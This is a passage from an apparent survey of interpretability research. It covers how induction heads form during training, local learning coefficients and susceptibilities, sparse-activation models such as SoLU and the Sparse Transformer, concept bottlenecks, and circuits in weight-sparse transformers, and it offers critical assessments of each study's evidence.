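Gradient descent increases $a$ at the rate $bc(1 - abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. By the time each has reached 0.5, the rate is about 0.22, or 22 times as fast. The loss therefore stays flat for a while and then falls steeply. But if $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, the rate is $1 - a$, and $a$ approaches its final value smoothly, without the initial plateau.

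The team used clamping to find the corresponding parts of the real circuit. Throughout training, they held chosen activations at the values a working circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest.

| What the team supplied | How the loss fell while the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
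| The whole previous-token head | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Finding the matching item, including the previous-token head | Smoothly |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smoothly |

They conclude that three parts of the circuit interact: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Which part delays the circuit's formation depends on the data. Adding image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the sudden drop.

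Clamping also showed that spare heads sped up learning, which ablating the finished network would have missed. The second layer had eight heads, but the finished network hardly needed the spare ones. Its accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head, and also about 98% with that head removed. When the team allowed only one second-layer head from the start of training, the network still learned the task, but later.

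These results come from a small network trained on an artificial task. In a language model, a previous-token head also serves other purposes, so the model's parts are less likely to be useless on their own.

### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem enough to prove results about it. Their model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, sees one of the items again, and has to output its label. Every weight starts at zero, and each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data. If rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged, training can change only 19 independent numbers, however large the model is. Each number scales a fixed pattern in a weight matrix.

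Only three of the 19 numbers were large at the end of training:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that now carries a matching item.
- $\gamma$ sends the label found this way to the output.

Together they form an induction head. The team then trained the model again with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero, and the head formed in almost the same way, slightly faster. So in this setting, the head doesn't grow out of an earlier structure that later disappears. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds in a language model, where the 19-number description doesn't apply. The simplified model also stores each layer's output in separate coordinates, so superposition can't interfere.

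With some further assumptions, the team proves that the three numbers always grow in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Before attention has learned anything, it returns an average of everything in the context. The right label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$, which provides a weak signal for increasing $\gamma$. The gradient for $\beta$ depends on two such diluted signals, so it is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have grown, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly. The whole process takes time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the context length should make the head take about four times as long to form.

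In longer training runs on real text, context length also affects when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts this timing, regardless of model size. How often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat also strongly affects how the heads form.

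No special batch of text seems to set off the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored training samples by their influence on an induction head and found that the influential ones were spread evenly over training, although the head appeared abruptly. Samples from much earlier or later were also effective when the researchers moved them into the window in which the head forms. The head kept developing even when they masked 95% of the samples in that window. These results are consistent with the circuit's parts building up steadily and the circuit starting to work once they are strong enough.

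### Stages in the loss landscape

Each of these experiments started from a circuit that researchers already understood. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead look for changes without specifying what is forming. They use the loss landscape, the loss as a function of all the weights. Many small changes to a trained network's weights usually hardly affect the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures how much freedom there is to make such changes, with a lower LLC meaning more freedom.

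To define it, take a setting $w^*$ of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in simple cases. With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the allowed settings run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. The loss $w^4$ is flatter near zero and gives $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. With two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, and $\lambda = 1$. If the loss ignored the second weight, $\lambda$ would fall back to 1/2. The LLC therefore counts, roughly,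 how many weights the network has to set precisely, and also takes account of how precisely.

Nobody can compute such a volume for millions of weights. Researchers instead sample settings near $w^*$, with noise pushing the weights around while the loss and a pull towards $w^*$ hold them back, and compute

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high loss. If many changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the sampled weights have nearly the same loss as $w^*$ and the estimate is low.

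The reason for expecting stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A learner that weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains $n$ examples will mostly favour the region with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n .$$

Suppose a second region has a loss 0.01 lower than the first but an LLC 10 higher. A Bayesian learner favors the first region until $0.01n$ exceeds $10\log n$, at about 9,100 examples, and then switches to the second. Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, so this is only an analogy. Hoogland and colleagues use it to motivate placing boundaries between developmental stages wherever the LLC levels off during training.

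They applied the rule to a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps. It gave five stages. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, who studied the same model, describe them as follows:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | Up to 900 | The model learns common pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | From 900 | It learns longer common phrases, some with gaps |
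| LM3 | Until about 9,000 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 9,000 to 17,500 | Induction heads begin to form |
| LM5 | 17,500 to the end | Not identified |

Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after they had found the boundaries, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Training runs with other seeds had similar divisions, which lends the result some support. The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one, though the team obtained stable estimates when the pull towards $w^*$ was strong enough. The boundaries also depend on how the team smoothed the curve and how flat they required it to be.

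LM3 and LM4 occur in the opposite order to the one Muşat and colleagues proved for their simplified task, where the first layer's attention is the last to develop. Training on real text probably explains the difference, because attending to the previous token helps a language model with common phrases on its own. In the simplified task, it helps only as part of the induction head.

### Susceptibilities

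The LLC gives one number for a whole network. To find out which component is involved in which prediction, *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities for language models. Take a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right].$$

The covariance is taken over weights sampled near the trained ones, in much the same way as for the LLC. $L$ is the loss on text in general, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and $\phi_C$ is how much the general loss rises when only the weights in $C$ change.

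Suppose sampling gives two equally likely settings of a head's weights. The first raises the general loss by 0.1 and leaves the token's loss 1 above the general loss. The second raises the general loss by 0.3 and leaves the token's loss 2 above it. The covariance is $0.35 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.05$, so the susceptibility is −0.05. A negative value means that changes that damage the head tend to raise this token's loss in particular, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head hinders it.

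Wang and colleagues computed this for all 16 heads of the 3-million-weight model on 260,000 tokens in context, and followed the resulting lists of 16 numbers through training. Most of the variation, 99% at step 900 and 95% at the end, lay along one direction, which separates tokens that the heads generally support from tokens they generally suppress. The small remainder contains more specific structure, including a second direction that distinguishes tokens that complete a repeated pair. The heads that contribute most distinctively to this second direction are those of the induction circuit. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, the second direction's share of the variation rose from 2.3% to 6.4% during stage LM4, between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

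The method also revealed an unexpected structure. In a plot made with UMAP, a technique that places similar points close together, spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces formed a separate "spacing fin", arranged by how many spaces came before. This arrangement shows that the model's response varies with the number of preceding spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count them, but they do not describe a mechanism for counting. The fin appeared in all four training seeds, though it developed differently in two of them. The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens and probably makes the fin more prominent.

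Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm connects each of 780,000 tokens in context to those with the most similar susceptibilities, then identifies groups with many connections inside and few leading out. It found 510 clusters. One contains contraction endings such as "'m" and "'ve", and another contains exponents of 2 in formulas. Decimal points and full stops that end sentences fall into different clusters, even though they are the same token.

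The team also offers a theory of why clusters form. It treats the text distribution as a combination of patterns that each partly explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. Two tokens should have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. They will also have similar susceptibilities if the reasons differ but the model hasn't learned the difference, so a cluster reflects both the text and the model. Computing the patterns would require the true probabilities of all text, so the theory can explain clusters but can't yet predict which ones will form.

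Half of the clusters had a matching SAE latent in Pythia-70M, and the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, so they aren't specific to one small model or one method. But both methods sort the same kind of text, and SAEs fitted to random networks also produce latents with accurate descriptions, so the match doesn't establish that training built a separate structure for each cluster. It would be stronger evidence if the same clusters were missing from an untrained network.

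### What this adds to fitted dictionaries

Susceptibilities avoid the main difficulty in following latents through training. They are measured on attention heads, which keep the same place in the network throughout training, so heads don't need to be matched between checkpoints and no fitting step can make one falsely seem to appear or disappear. Susceptibilities also measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so they are closer to an intervention than a latent's activity is.

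They give less detail, though. A head can serve many purposes at once, and researchers can't identify the features that pass through it from a list of 16 numbers. They also have to describe the clusters, as they do latents, and risk reading too much into a few examples. The values could also depend on the sampling settings. Wang and colleagues used four runs of 100 draws, with a fixed step size and a fixed pull towards the trained weights, and different settings would explore a different neighbourhood. The detailed results so far come from models with 3 million and 14 million weights. In larger models, researchers have mainly checked clusters found in the small ones.

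### Gradual features and sudden circuits

Features can grow slowly even when circuits appear suddenly, and the induction head shows both patterns. In the 3-million-weight model, how much the induction heads read from the previous-token heads rose gradually from about step 2,000, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, but most of the change in in-context learning came after step 9,000. "Sudden" changes also take up different shares of training. Stage LM4 lasted for 17% of that model's training, while the window in the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied lasted for perhaps 1–2%.

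Two studies, taken together, suggest that some features associated with a circuit may form after the circuit already works. In the crosscoder study of Pythia by Ge and colleagues, most induction latents arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, using Pythia's training configuration, already copied random sequences with 93.7% accuracy at step 5,000. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough. If the timing is similar in both, those latents can't be what first enabled the model to copy. They may be later features that use the induction heads' output, or the crosscoder may have been slow to form latents for an ability the model already had.

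## Networks in which few neurons are active at once

When a latent seems to form late in training, the network may have changed, or the dictionary fitted to it may only make it look that way. Researchers would not face this ambiguity if the network's own neurons were its features, because neurons keep their positions throughout training and are the same for everyone who studies the network. Researchers could then also test a method such as an SAE by checking whether it recovers the neurons.

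Features in ordinary language models share neurons, perhaps because features that are rarely active can do so without hurting the model's performance much. A designer can make sharing hurt performance more by limiting how many neurons are active at once, and can reduce the need for sharing by adding many more neurons.

### SoLU and the features it hid

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

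$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so a large value in one neuron reduces the fractions for the others. Suppose a feature lies on one of four neurons and gives the values (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is instead spread over all four neurons as (2, 2, 2, 2), the vector still has a length of 4, but SoLU reduces it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1. This should push training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

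On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread. But LayerNorm removes any factor that all the neurons have in common, including the sum that SoLU divides by, so

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x}),$$

where the product is taken neuron by neuron. Large values still gain on small ones, but if SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again.

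Evaluators who didn't know which model each neuron came from spent a minute or two looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, they found one for 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons from each version, that is about 25 neurons versus 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

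The evaluators saw only strong activations, measured before the LayerNorm. One member of the team also sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result is what one would expect if spread-out features pass through SoLU as small activations. The team warned that researchers could miss these features and wrongly believe they had found everything. In a later note, the team said that top examples are probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

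### Keeping eight neurons and discarding the rest

A TopK rule closes this route by setting weak activations to exactly zero, since no rescaling can bring them back. *TopK Language Models* (2025) built such a rule into transformers and reported competitive performance for a moderate increase in size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used one to build a testbed for interpretability methods. Their network has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and its MLP computes

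$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

With $K = 2$, for example, the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.4) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4). Each row of $V_{\text{in}}$ holds the pattern one neuron responds to, and each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ holds the vector one neuron adds to the residual stream. The output is therefore a sum of at most $K$ known vectors, and SAEs are designed for activations with this structure.

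The team trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer had $256M$ neurons, with $M$ between 1 and 64, and at most $K$ of them could be active at each token, with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Most of the experiments use the model with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. The team gave nearly silent neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps, but 3.5% of the neurons in this model still ended up dead, as did 22.9% when $M$ was 64.

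A simple formula fits the final losses of the 35 models fairly well:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

For the main model, the formula gives $1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969 \approx 1.44$, while the measured loss was 1.466. The error of about 0.025 nats is more than half of the 0.044 reduction in loss that the formula predicts from raising $K$ from 8 to 64, even though this model was one of those used in the fit.

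The formula also implies that when $K$ falls from 64 to 8, the network needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse models may not have to perform worse. The increase is larger relative to a network with no limit on activity. The dense model with the same loss had $M = 4$, so the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons and MLP weights.

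### How monosemantic the neurons are

The team scored 100 neurons by detection, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. The explainer saw only the contexts that activated a neuron most, and the scorer judged 20 other excerpts. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M = 1$ | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M = 4$ (same loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
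| Dense, $M = 32$ (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M = 32$, $K = 8$ | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The dense model of the same width also scored far below the sparse one, so the gain doesn't come from width alone. But such scores make rarely active units look better than they are, because the excerpts where a unit is inactive seldom resemble those where it is active. The average neuron in the sparse model is active on at most 0.1% of tokens, and dense neurons are presumably active much more often. Since SAEs fitted to random networks can score well too, an untrained network with the same TopK rule would be a useful control.

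The team also published examples at several activation strengths for 20 random neurons. One neuron in layer 2 is active on lessons at the end of stories. Its strongest examples include "learned a hard lesson", and its weakest still include "learned that" and "learned her lesson". A neuron in layer 3 is less consistent. The team describes it as active on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something beautiful: a rainbow". At half its maximum strength, it is mostly active on the "a" after the punctuation. At a tenth, it is active on "that", "in" and "it", including in a sentence about regretting throwing away a telephone. The description fits this neuron's strong activations but misses many weak ones, as could happen with SoLU.

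The TopK rule may also encourage absorption. If a neuron for "short" also represents "starts with S", the network frees one of its eight places for active neurons. This would be a fault in an SAE's dictionary, but in the Sparse Transformer the merged neuron would be a real unit of the network, though harder to describe neatly. The rule also does not remove superposition from the residual stream, where each layer writes along 8,192 directions in a 256-dimensional space.

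### Circuits of about twelve neurons

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small group that preserved it when they set all other neurons to zero. Their faithfulness and completeness scores are probabilities divided by the original probability, with no baseline subtracted, so a perfect circuit again scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

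Eleven neurons gave a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Some respond to words such as "something", others to a character's hunger, and others promote "eat". Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median size was 12.

These circuits are small partly because few neurons are active on any one prompt. With five layers and eight active neurons per layer for each token, a ten-token prompt has at most 400 active neurons. Setting any other neuron to zero changes nothing unless the edit brings it into the top eight. This also weakens the control, in which ablating 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged. The network has 40,960 neurons, so about nine in ten random sets of 11 would contain no neuron that was active on the prompt. Random sets of active neurons would have been a better control.

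Many of the circuits also leave out other parts of the model that can make the same prediction. For a prompt ending "looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still gave "mirror" 91% of its original probability. Of the 15 circuits that reached the faithfulness threshold, only nine had a completeness of 0.2 or less at that size. The circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what attention contributes. The team gives no circuits for its dense models, so it's unclear how much the TopK rule helped.

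To confirm the role of the hunger neuron, the team set it to −5 times its normal activation. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell, while those of words such as "spin" rose. This supports the description, but a neuron's activation after a ReLU is never negative, so the change put the network in a state it could not reach by itself. Setting the neuron to zero would have been a cleaner test of its normal role.

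Limiting how many neurons are active at once also doesn't limit how many weights connect the neurons. A forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes this limit from training a network with most of its weights at zero.

### Testing dictionaries against known neurons

The Sparse Transformer offers something that ordinary language models lack, a known set of vectors for a dictionary to recover. The team fitted an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents, to the output of the MLP in layer 2. For each true output vector, the team found the latent with the most similar direction and averaged the cosine similarities:

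| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24. Both methods therefore did better than chance, but neither came close to recovering every vector. The first transcoder's squared error was only about 1% of the variation in the output, which again shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having the right directions.

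The transcoder had an advantage because it shared the layer's width, sparsity and form (a linear map, a TopK step and another linear map). Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also outperformed the SAE with other sparsity rules, when its form no longer matched the layer's exactly. They add that the SAE's assumptions also hold exactly, because every output is a sum of at most eight of 8,192 fixed vectors, and the SAE could learn the true $V_{\text{out}}$ as its decoder.

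This reply addresses the decoder but not the encoder. The transcoder receives the MLP's input, so it can determine which neurons are active with one linear map and a threshold. The SAE has to infer this from the output, where the neurons' vectors overlap. If the 8,192 vectors pointed in random directions and eight were active at equal strength, simple dot products would give some inactive neurons readings about two-thirds as large as an active neuron's. A neuron active at half that strength could easily be missed. Changing the sparsity rule doesn't remove the transcoder's advantage, and the width stayed at 8,192 throughout.

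The result is still good evidence that transcoders recover this kind of layer better. But in an ordinary MLP, where several features may share each neuron, the transcoder's encoder may be too simple as well.

### Squeezing sparse neurons into a dense layer

The team also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons of layer 2. Its squared error was about 8% of the variation in the sparse layer's output. To find out how the dense MLP had stored the sparse neurons, the team averaged each dense neuron's activity over the inputs that activated a given sparse neuron, and repeated this for every sparse neuron. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity for a typical sparse neuron. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the association with a dense neuron. These numbers are consistent, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons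 as dense ones and $20 \times 8 = 160$. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and that promote different kinds of words.

The count of 150 is based on activity, so it may include sparse neurons that merely tend to be active alongside the ones a dense neuron represents. The weights separately suggest that dense neurons are mixtures of sparse ones. The team averaged the sparse neurons' weight vectors in proportion to their association with each dense neuron, and this average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

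This shows that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arise this way, because here the dense layer was trained only to copy an existing sparse one. The dense copy would still make a harder test for transcoders. Researchers could fit a transcoder to it and check whether they recover the original 8,192 neurons.

The team has released all 35 models with checkpoints at every 10% of training. Each neuron keeps its position, so researchers can follow it across checkpoints without matching latents, unless the team gave it new random weights. The checkpoints are 30,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to show when a sudden change happened. All 35 models share a random seed, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the same neurons would form from a different seed.

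### Concepts named in advance

In the Sparse Transformer, training determines what the neurons represent, and researchers describe them afterwards. With a concept bottleneck, researchers choose the concepts first and train the network to base its predictions on them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the strict version, the output depends only on the predicted concepts, which often lowers accuracy because a fixed list leaves out useful information.

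Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, relaxed this for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. It fills in hidden tokens a block at a time, where most language models predict the next token. The team used language models to build a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the training text with them. Before the final step that produces the logits, Steerling splits its vector $h$ into three parts:

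$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the named concepts' directions, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of about 100,000 directions that training finds without labels, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, the logit for a token $y$ with output vector $W_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

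This split is exact, and so is the change in the logit if someone subtracts one concept's contribution at this point and leaves everything else alone. But the equation holds for any choice of directions, even random ones, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Showing that the concepts' names are right therefore requires separate evidence. The split also doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed $h$.

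Information can get past the named concepts through both of the other parts. The team tried removing the residual in a smaller model, but kept it because performance fell too much. To measure how much the model relies on it, they report the share

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|},$$

which averaged 0.876 in Steerling. This counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it could be high even if the named ones contributed little. The absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the three terms are 10, −9 and 1, the share is 0.95, yet the residual supplies half of the total logit of 2.

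The named concepts can carry information that their names leave out. Their activities are continuous, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes how such values can encode other concepts or clues about the answer. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the predicted activities with the true labels during training. They phased out this replacement in a shorter stage after the main training run so that training matched normal use, but this means the prediction loss can again add extra information to the concepts.

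The paper misleadingly claims that the design "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own direction. To save memory, the team restricted the 100,000 or so unnamed directions to a space of 256 dimensions, so they have to overlap heavily. With separate directions, nobody has to search for the concepts, but they can still interfere with one another.

Near the end of the main training run, the team intervened on the model by adding the directions of 72 concepts to its activations, and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. The text scored higher for the intended concept than when the team asked for the concept in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but lower for quality (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the team added their directions. The team attributes this to the absence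 of such edits from training, and included them in the next stage.

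## Networks in which most weights are zero

A designer can limit how many connections each neuron has, instead of how many neurons are active at once. In a weight-sparse network, training sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero at OpenAI and found small circuits in them. Researchers have since questioned whether those circuits describe what the networks compute.

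### Why few connections should help

A channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream. If two neurons write the concept "inside a string" to its own channel and six later neurons read it, this takes 8 nonzero weights. If the concept is spread over four channels, each of the eight neurons needs four weights, for a total of 32. A dense network already has those weights, so spreading the concept out requires no extra weights, but a network with a fixed number of nonzero weights has to take the other 24 from its other connections.

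Sparsity also makes individual channels of the residual stream worth examining. In an ordinary transformer, nothing makes features line up with these channels. But rotating a sparse network's residual stream would make most of its zero weights nonzero, so the weights can be sparse only in particular coordinates. The hope is that those coordinates match concepts.

That encourages separate channels for different concepts but does not guarantee them, since two concepts that rarely occur together can still share a channel. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in their more complex circuits are often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

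### Training and pruning

The team trained transformers on Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually fell steadily over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. Keeping far fewer activations worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

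To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or one component's reading from or writing to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if not:

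$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i ,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. (A switch has no useful gradient, so the team substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.) The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The switches are the same for every prompt and token, so the circuit describes the whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

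When the sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily perform the task without them.

However, counting edges favours sparse networks. Ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network but may have only a dozen in a sparse one, even if the same nodes matter in both. Comparing node counts would be fairer.

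Making the weights sparser without changing the model's size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

### Closing a string

The team spent about a day of one researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
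2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the final token is a positive constant.
3. The head copies the type of quote to the final token, where it raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

If $d_j$ is the detector's signal at token $j$, $c_j$ the type signal and $q$ the constant query, the head returns

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q d_j}\, c_j}{\sum_j e^{q d_j}} .$$

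If $q = 5$ and $d_j$ is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, the quote gets $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or 94%, of the attention. If $c_j$ is 1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the output is 0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. The team therefore hopes researchers could find such circuits by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. The constant query is also an approximation. Imposing it on all text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output did.

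### A prediction from the bracket circuit

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head attends almost equally to every token so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. The result is roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens so far}} .$$

A later head turns the depth signal into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, an extra constant in the denominator of the attention formula that lets the head attend to almost nothing. When the signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing, but a strong signal makes the head raise the probability of two closing brackets.

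Anyone who knows this mechanism can work out how to fool it. Here are some made-up inputs, with a threshold of 0.07:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Brackets predicted | Brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 30 | 0.13 | 2 | 1 |

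Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the model. On long lists, the unpruned model failed as the depth signal weakened. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the task, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that the team hadn't used to find the circuit. The errors also occurred in the unpruned model, so pruning can't have caused them.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This suggests that they may average over the context in the same way, but many other mechanisms would also do worse on long inputs. Finding a depth signal in a dense model and showing that it weakens as the input gets longer would be more convincing.

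The explanation is also incomplete. Its diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges between them. The team removed some components that seemed only to repeat or amplify a signal, and rescaled the rest to compensate. Replacing two of these components with linear functions of earlier signals raised the loss about a fifth as much as ablating them did, so they were mostly but not entirely redundant. The team warns that such rescaling can hide superposition.

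The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The team describes this circuit as only partly interpretable and doubts that anyone could easily trace it or the bracket circuit without data from the task.

### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

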